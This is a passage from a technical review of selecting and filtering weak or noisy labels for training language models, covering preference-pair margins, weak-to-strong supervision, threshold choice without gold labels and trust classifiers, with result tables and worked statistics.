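| Largest implicit margins | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Both margins combined | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| All pairs | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons. Pairs with the largest margins beat random pairs in four of the six. In the other two, they did worse than random pairs. The gap was two points for pairs selected by external margin on HH-RLHF, which is within the sampling error for 400 test prompts, and almost 16 points for pairs selected by implicit margin on TL;DR.

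The policy learned the most negative pairs as quickly as the most positive ones, and the negative pairs severely damaged it. When the label and the margin come from different sources, a filter must therefore use the sign of the margin, because keeping every pair with a large absolute margin would include the worst labels.

Combining the two margins was the only selection rule that did well on all three datasets. Deng and colleagues convert each margin into a probability, p₁ or p₂, that the label is correct, and then compute

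p = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Combining two probabilities of 0.9 gives 0.99, while combining 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.5. The formula assumes that the two sources err independently. This is more plausible for the external and implicit margins, which were only weakly correlated, than for the implicit margins of a 1-billion and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which were strongly correlated. Agreement between two models of different sizes from the same family is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between judges of different kinds.

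A second experiment trained 8-billion-parameter policies on 6,000 pairs, a tenth of the data. The "base" policy had only brief instruction training, while the "instruct" policy was already a finished chat model. A Llama chat model wrote the responses in the second dataset. The table shows length-adjusted win rates, in percent, on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Pairs selected | Base, UltraFeedback | Instruct, UltraFeedback | Base, Llama responses | Instruct, Llama responses |
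|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.33 | 22.74 | 11.58 | 31.51 |
| Most similar responses | 13.93 | 28.19 | 11.12 | 34.95 |
| Largest external margins | 16.61 | 26.28 | 21.11 | 35.10 |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.33 | 29.71 | 18.88 | 33.71 |
| Both margins combined | 19.53 | 30.03 | 21.67 | 36.36 |
| All pairs | 17.32 | 28.64 | 19.92 | 32.31 |

Pairs of similar responses did worse than large-margin pairs for the base policy. For the instruct policy, they did better than the pairs with the largest external margins on UltraFeedback and those with the largest implicit margins on the Llama responses, but never better than the pairs chosen by the combined rule. This fits the idea that fine distinctions are useful mainly to a model that has already learned the coarse ones, which may partly explain why studies disagree about hard pairs.

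Some of the gain seems to come from length. Without the length adjustment, the combined rule beat training on all pairs by 3.6 to 4.0 points. With the adjustment, the lead ranged from 1.4 to 4.1 points and averaged 2.3. The sampling error of a single score is about 1.5 points. For the largest policy tested, a Qwen chat model with 14 billion parameters, the lead fell from 2.9 points to 0.2 with the adjustment.

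### When the judge is weaker than the policy

The 3-billion-parameter model in *Less is More* was weaker than most of the policies it selected data for, but it did not produce the labels. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used a weaker model as the judge. They trained the 125-million-parameter OPT-125M on part of HH-RLHF, used its implicit rewards to label the rest, and trained policies roughly 10 to 100 times larger on those labels.

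The judge agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of the pairs. Even so, a separate large reward model scored policies trained on the judge's preferences about as high as policies trained on the human labels, and sometimes higher. When GPT-4 compared responses from the two kinds of policy, each won about equally often.

Tao and Li then applied a nearly perfect filter, training a 1.3-billion-parameter policy on only the pairs where the judge matched the human label. Its average score was 4.78, compared with 4.84 for a policy trained on all the judge's labels. The filter did not improve the score, although it also removed almost 40% of the data.

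One reason is that the disputed pairs were close calls. On average, the large reward model scored the judge's choice 2.27 points above the alternative when it matched the human label, and only 0.36 points below when it did not. In 44.3% of the disputed pairs, the judge's choice scored higher than the human's. Tao and Li also asked GPT-4 about each pair ten times and recorded the share of answers in the majority, which averaged 0.84 on matching pairs and 0.66 on disputed ones. Ten coin flips would average about 0.62.

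A margin filter is good at finding these errors, but they also do the least harm when left in. A policy trained only on the disputed pairs still improved by 1.79 points over the raw pretrained model. The preferences probably contributed little to this gain, because the procedure finetunes each policy on the judge's chosen responses before DPO starts, and finetuning on almost any reasonable chat responses would improve a raw model.

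Results for reward models are less encouraging. When Burns and colleagues trained reward models on weak labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) almost never passed 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in size. Supervising through a chain of intermediate models did not help. Two steps that leave the weak labels unchanged raised PGR. The best method, finetuning the student on the conversations without their ratings, added 10 to 20 points. Also stopping training at the best point according to gold labels brought the total to between 30% and 40%.

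Wen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the closest test of a filter in this setting. They tuned earlier methods, including high-confidence filtering, on chat preferences, and none recovered more than 23% of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.23). A brief search found no study that filters a weaker judge's preferences by margin and then trains a stronger policy on what remains.

These results may differ from Tao and Li's because the studies measured different things. Tao and Li scored a policy's responses and argue that accuracy on noisy human preferences is a questionable measure. Random noise in the test labels can't explain a low PGR, because it shrinks the gaps between supervisor, student and ceiling by the same factor. Consistent quirks of the annotators could explain part of it, since a ceiling model trained on their labels learns the quirks and gets credit for them on the test. Wang and colleagues'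 results fit this explanation, because the uncorrected reward models did better only on the original human labels. Dropping a weak judge's small margins would not teach the student those quirks.

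## Choosing a threshold without gold labels

A developer who filters weak labels has to pick a threshold before knowing how well the student will perform. Researchers, however, can use the gold answers in their datasets to see which thresholds worked. How much of a published gain a developer can expect depends on which steps of the experiment used those answers.

### Where the published thresholds came from

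| Study | Rule for the cut-off | Gold labels behind the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and Yang | Keep the half of the questions with the lowest entropy | None described |
| EleutherAI | Drop the 10% of labels that conflict most with a probe | None |
| Shi and colleagues | Train a student at each of seven or eight thresholds and report the best | The test set |
| Lang and colleagues, cut statistic | Train at each of ten coverages and keep the best | A validation set |
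| Gao and colleagues | Keep margins above 0.8 | The margins come from the gold reward model |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, main experiments | Keep a fixed number of labels | Gold answers set the number, except on chess |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, calibration | Use the lowest cut-off that limits wrong labels to 10% | 3,000 labels from the target task |

A developer without gold labels could copy only two of the cut-offs, Guo and Yang's median and EleutherAI's 10%. However, Guo and Yang write that they set the median "empirically", which may mean that they compared it with other cut-offs on gold data.

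Shi and colleagues scored every threshold on the test questions and describe no separate validation set, so the best score in each sweep is partly luck. If eight thresholds were equally good and their sampling errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true one by about 1.4 standard errors on average, or 1.6 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on the 500 MATH questions. The real inflation is smaller because the students all answered the same questions, so their errors are correlated.

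The fixed number of labels in the main experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues also depends on gold answers. On multiple-choice questions, they counted the supervisor's correct answers and kept that many labels, up to 2,000. On mathematics, they multiplied the count by the expected purity of the selected labels. They did this to give every selection method the same amount of data, and they never used the gold answers to choose individual labels. But the size of the training set still depends on the supervisor's accuracy, which a developer would have to estimate. A random sample of 100 gold answers would give that accuracy to within about ten percentage points.

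### Validation on weak labels

Without gold labels, the obvious way to choose a threshold is to hold back some weak labels, train a student at each threshold, and keep the student that agrees best with the held-back labels. EleutherAI chose its stopping points this way. Whether this works depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes.

Take yes-or-no questions and a supervisor with a random error rate e. A student of accuracy a agrees with the supervisor when both are right or both are wrong:

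agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If the weak labels' error rate e is below one half, a student's agreement with the held-back labels rises with its accuracy, so agreement ranks the students correctly. Differences in agreement are only 1 − 2e times as large as differences in accuracy, so with 25% errors the developer needs about four times as many validation questions as with gold labels. Weak labels are cheap, so the extra questions add little cost.

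Weak validation can rank students in the wrong order when one of them learns the supervisor's systematic errors. Suppose the supervisor is right on 75% of binary questions. A student that is 85% accurate, with mistakes independent of the supervisor's, agrees with 67.5% of the weak labels. Another student gives the supervisor's answer on a random 97% of the questions and the opposite answer on the rest, so it is right on 0.97 × 0.75 + 0.03 × 0.25 = 73.5% of them. Weak validation scores the second student 29.5 points higher, although it is 11.5 points less accurate.

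Aiming for a particular level of agreement doesn't solve the problem. A perfect student would agree with this supervisor 75% of the time. A student that copied the supervisor on half the questions and flipped a coin on the others would also agree 75% of the time, but it would be only 62.5% accurate.

The bias also works against the most helpful filters. Suppose the supervisor correctly answers all the easy questions, which make up 70% of the pool. On the other 30%, it has low confidence and always outputs "yes", which is correct half the time. Overall, 85% of its labels are correct.

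| Student | Accuracy | Agreement with new weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on every label, learns to say "yes" to hard questions | 85% | 100% |
| Trained on confident labels only, right on 80% of hard questions | 94% | 85% |

The confidence filter has worked as intended, but the student trained without it scores higher on the weak validation labels. Filtering the validation labels too would not help, because only easy questions would remain and both students would agree with every label.

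A second supervisor could help if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If such a supervisor were 75% accurate and labeled the validation questions, the copier from the earlier example would agree with it 61.75% of the time and the better student 67.5%, so the ranking would be correct again. But models trained on similar text often share mistakes, and the benefit shrinks as the overlap grows.

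### Model selection with and without gold labels

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested weak validation on eight English text datasets, with weak labels from simple rules and RoBERTa as the student. They compared five training methods. The simplest finetuned the student on all the weak labels. L2R learned a weight for each weak label to maximize the student's performance on gold validation data, and another method learned to correct the labels. The last two, BOND and COSINE, also trained the student on its own predictions.

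They chose the training settings and the stopping point using gold validation labels, weak validation labels, or a random pick from the list of candidate settings. A method counted as useful only if its student was more accurate than the weak labels, meaning its PGR was above zero.

All five methods outperformed the weak labels when given gold validation labels, but barely did so when given weak validation labels. Students selected with weak validation labels were also no better than students with random settings, though this comparison covers only three methods because L2R and the label-correcting method can't run without validation data.

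The result is a warning for anyone who tunes a threshold, but it probably overstates the danger in weak-to-strong training, because rules make mistakes that a student can easily learn, which is the worst case for weak validation. Burns and colleagues found that student models usually beat their supervisors even when weak labels were used to choose the stopping point, although the students lost part of the possible gain.

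In most cases, five gold labels per class were enough for the methods to produce a student that beat the weak labels, and the benefit leveled off at around 30 per class. Zhu and colleagues then tested whether those gold labels would be more useful as training data. On most of the classification tasks, a student trained directly on 10 to 20 gold examples per class matched or beat COSINE, which used the same examples only for validation. COSINE was better with fewer than five per class.

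Results varied more on tasks that require finding names in text. Direct training needed 50 gold sentences to come out ahead on one of them and 400 on the other, which is 0.3% of the number of weakly labeled sentences COSINE had. With both kinds of data, a student finetuned on the weak labels and then on the gold ones did almost as well as any of the more elaborate methods, even with five gold examples per class.

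*Stronger Than You Think* (2025) counts weak supervision as useful only if it does significantly better than training on the validation labels alone. Weak supervision with a threshold tuned on 500 gold labels should meet the same standard, since a developer could train on those labels directly.

### How many gold labels a comparison needs

Even a developer who keeps gold labels for validation may have too few to tell thresholds apart. Oliver and colleagues raised this problem for semi-supervised learning in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018). Their calculation treats the validation error as an average of independent right-or-wrong outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, then gives the number of examples needed to measure accuracy to within ε with probability 1 − δ:

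n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 labeled examples, close to the 20,000 they mention. The methods they compared often differed by a point or less, and the labeled training sets were many times smaller than 20,000.

They also drew ten separate validation sets of each size from SVHN. Validation sets as large as the labeled training set could separate some of the methods, but sets a tenth of that size, which they consider realistic, could not. *DMT* (2020) points out that most earlier work tuned on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, more than the number of labeled images in the training set. It uses only 200, and scores each answer by the probability the model gives to the correct class, which can reveal differences that a count of right answers misses. *Matching Distributions via Optimal Transport for Semi-Supervised Learning*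 (2020) also found that its choice of settings became more stable as the validation set grew.

Thresholds are easier to compare when every student answers the same gold questions. Suppose two students are each about 80% accurate, and on 5% of the questions exactly one of them is right. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 if each student had answered a separate set of 1,000. A few hundred gold questions would probably have been enough to tell the 30% threshold from the 70% one for Llama 3 on MATH, where the gap was 7.2 points. They would not have been enough on GSM8K, where most thresholds gave accuracies within a point of each other.

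A small validation set can also help a method avoid bad settings, which takes less precision than ranking two good ones. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) found that, on four medical image datasets, tuning with a limited number of labels improved the test results of each method it examined.

### What a wrong threshold costs

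The sweeps of Shi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what a developer loses by guessing the threshold. The next table shows what percentage of the best threshold's gain over naive training each threshold kept. A value of 0 means the student matched the naively trained one, and a negative value means it did worse.

| Threshold | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | Deepseek, GSM8K | Deepseek, MATH |
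|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82 | 0 | 72 | 100 |
| 40% | 85 | 36 | 98 | 64 |
| 50% | 75 | 39 | 84 | 18 |
| 60% | 96 | 58 | 91 | −23 |
| 70% | 100 | 100 | 100 | −9 |
| 80% | 96 | 83 | 77 | −41 |
| 90% | 97 | 75 | 69 | −109 |
| 100% | 58 | −64 | 59 | not reported |
| Average | 86 | 41 | 81 | 0 |

On GSM8K with Llama 3, guessing the threshold seems to do little harm. The worst of the eight thresholds gave a PGR of 60%, compared with 99% for the best and 7% for naive training. Any threshold from 30% to 90% kept about three quarters of the gain or more.

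The results on MATH are very different. With Llama 3, a threshold chosen at random would have kept about two fifths of the gain on average, and the strictest threshold did worse than naive training. With Deepseek, the average score over the seven thresholds was 16.8%, the same as the naive student's, so choosing at random would have gained nothing on average.

Even on GSM8K, part of the gain probably came from the vote among the supervisor's ten answers, which helps at any threshold, and not from the filter. Each cell also comes from a single training run, and the denominator is the best score picked on the test set. If luck inflated that score, the table understates how well the other thresholds did relative to the best one.

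Borrowing a threshold from a task with gold labels would have worked in most cases. The best threshold was 70% in three of the four sweeps. Borrowing it from any one of them would have kept the whole gain in the other two, but would have given a result 0.4 points below naive training on Deepseek's MATH. Borrowing 30% from Deepseek's MATH would have gained nothing on Llama 3's MATH. The safest single choice was 40%, which kept at least 36% of the gain in every sweep, but a developer could know this only after seeing all four. Shi and colleagues note that the best thresholds vary significantly between tasks and leave automatic selection to future work.

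Their second stage, which brings back dropped questions with new labels from the student, adds another threshold to guess. On GSM8K with Llama 3, all 16 combinations of thresholds improved on the first-stage student, but on MATH only 4 of 15 did. For example, the first-stage student at 70% scored 34.4% on MATH, and the five second-stage settings scored between 32.2% and 35.2%, with only one beating 34.4%. The second stage's reported gains on MATH therefore depend on choosing its threshold well.

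### A score learned from other gold labels

A threshold is easier to set when the confidence score ranks labels well. Uzunoğlu and colleagues spend gold labels on the score instead of the threshold, and take those labels from a different dataset where they are plentiful. Their hidden-state classifier, which they call a neural trust function, learns in three steps:

1. The supervisor answers questions that have gold labels, and the developer marks each answer right or wrong.
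2. A small network learns to predict the mark from the supervisor's hidden state at the last token of its answer.
3. The network scores the supervisor's answers on the target questions, and the student trains on the highest-scoring ones.

The classifier's AUC depends a good deal on the choice of hidden state, and also on the amount of gold data. On chess puzzles, the AUC was 0.96 with the last token of the answer, 0.77 with an average over the answer and 0.74 with the last token of the question. It rose from 0.76 with 100 gold examples to 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

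For the main test, they trained the classifier on MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets. All the selection methods kept the same number of labels. The table shows average accuracy (%) across the five datasets for students supervised by the smallest model in their own family.

| Student | Before training | Random selection | Answer probability | Answer probability, five examples in prompt | Classifier | Gold labels |
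|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery, the student's gain from training on the selected weak labels divided by its gain from training on gold labels. For the four Qwen students, recovery was 93–104% with the classifier, 76–87% with random selection, and 79–91% with answer probability. Without gold labels, selecting by confidence was barely better than selecting at random. Adding five worked examples to the supervisor's prompt before measuring its confidence raised recovery to 86–95%, closing much of the gap with the classifier. Those examples presumably need correct answers, but five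 are easy to obtain.

Recovery differs from PGR because it is measured from the untrained student's accuracy, not the supervisor's. The Qwen students' supervisor scored only 52.6%, far below the students' own accuracy before training. As a result, even random selection has a PGR of about 92% to 97%, compared with 98% to 101% for the classifier. These students were 1.0 to 1.5 points more accurate with the classifier than with random selection. The effect was larger for the OLMo student, which gained seven points with the classifier and less than one with random selection.

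The transfer from MMLU may also be easier than it appears. The classifier's AUC for the Qwen supervisor was between 0.997 and 1.000 on the two ARC sets and OpenBookQA, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. MMLU's public training file has about 100,000 questions, which matches the number that Uzunoğlu and colleagues give. Its compilers drew on other question sets, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the classifier trained on that file, it had probably seen gold answers to many of the questions it later scored.

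SciQ and SocialIQA are therefore the fairer test. On both, the classifier beat random selection for all four Qwen students in the table, by 0.2 to 2.5 points (1.3 on average). It beat answer probability with five examples by only 0.3 points on average, and scored lower in two of the eight comparisons.

Results on mathematics are better evidence that label-free confidence can fail. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters supervised an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on MATH. Before training, the student scored 45.8%. Its score fell to 43.0% with randomly selected labels, 41.3% with labels chosen by answer probability and 44.2% with labels chosen by self-reported confidence. Choosing labels with a classifier trained on GSM8K raised the student's score to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from gold labels. The classifier's gold labels came from an easier dataset of the same kind, which a developer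 could realistically have when the target task is too hard to grade.

The gold data must resemble the target task. A classifier trained on chess puzzles had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, little better than chance. Even within mathematics, the scores transferred better as a ranking than as probabilities. Scores learned from MATH had an expected calibration error of 0.08 to 0.14 on Omni-MATH, compared with an average of 0.03 for the Qwen supervisor on the multiple-choice sets. A developer who reused an absolute cut-off from MATH on Omni-MATH could therefore miss the intended purity by a wide margin.

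### A cut-off with a guarantee

If some gold labels from the target task are available, Uzunoğlu and colleagues offer a rule that limits the share of wrong labels. The developer chooses the highest acceptable share α and a tolerated chance of failure δ. For each candidate cut-off θ, the rule counts the n gold-labeled examples that score at least θ and the share r of them that the supervisor labeled wrongly. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper limit on the true share of wrong labels:

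U(θ) = r + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The rule picks the lowest cut-off for which U is at most α, so that it keeps as many labels as the limit allows.

The chess experiment used 3,000 gold-labeled puzzles and set both α and δ to 0.1. The chosen cut-off, 0.895, kept about 474 of these puzzles and 16.1% of the remaining pool. With n = 474, the square-root term is 0.049, so the rule allowed at most 5.1% of the weak labels on the kept calibration puzzles to be wrong. This stricter limit was meant to keep the error rate among the labels selected from the pool to at most 10%, and the actual rate was below that.

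The guarantee holds only for a cut-off chosen in advance. The rule tests up to 3,000 cut-offs on the same data, which makes it likelier that one passes by chance. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. At n = 474, this raises the square-root term to 0.104, so U would exceed the limit of 0.1 even if every selected label were correct. With the correction, the lowest U at any cut-off was 0.151, so none passed. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report the uncorrected version and acknowledge that its guarantee is weaker.

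A developer could test only about 100 cut-offs, or choose the cut-off on one half of the gold labels and check it on the other half. The second option removes the need for a correction. With the full correction and the same purity, the developer would need about 15,000 gold labels instead of 3,000. A tighter inequality than Hoeffding's would also help, because Hoeffding's allows for as much random variation as a coin flip, and labels that are 95% correct vary much less. With a limit designed for right-or-wrong outcomes, 24 wrong labels out of 474 would give a corrected U of roughly 11%, which still narrowly fails.

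The guarantee covers purity, not the student's accuracy. The developer still has to choose α, and a limit of 10% may be too strict when the pool is small. The remaining wrong labels may also be systematic.

A developer with 3,000 gold labels could train on them instead, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, but this would have been a poor use of them on chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student on chess puzzles, and it reached 1.6% accuracy with 1,000 gold labels, 4.0% with 5,000, and 35.4% with 50,000 weak labels selected by the classifier. Part of the difference comes from the length of training, since one pass over 5,000 puzzles in batches of 128 is only about 39 updates. Zhu and colleagues gave their students 6,000 updates on much easier tasks.

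In the same experiment, the best number of labels to keep depended on the student. When the classifier selected the labels, a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 27.4% after training on the top 25,000 and 25.4% after training on the top 50,000, while the 4-billion-parameter student scored 33.5% and 35.4%. A limit on the share of wrong labels would give both students the same cut-off.
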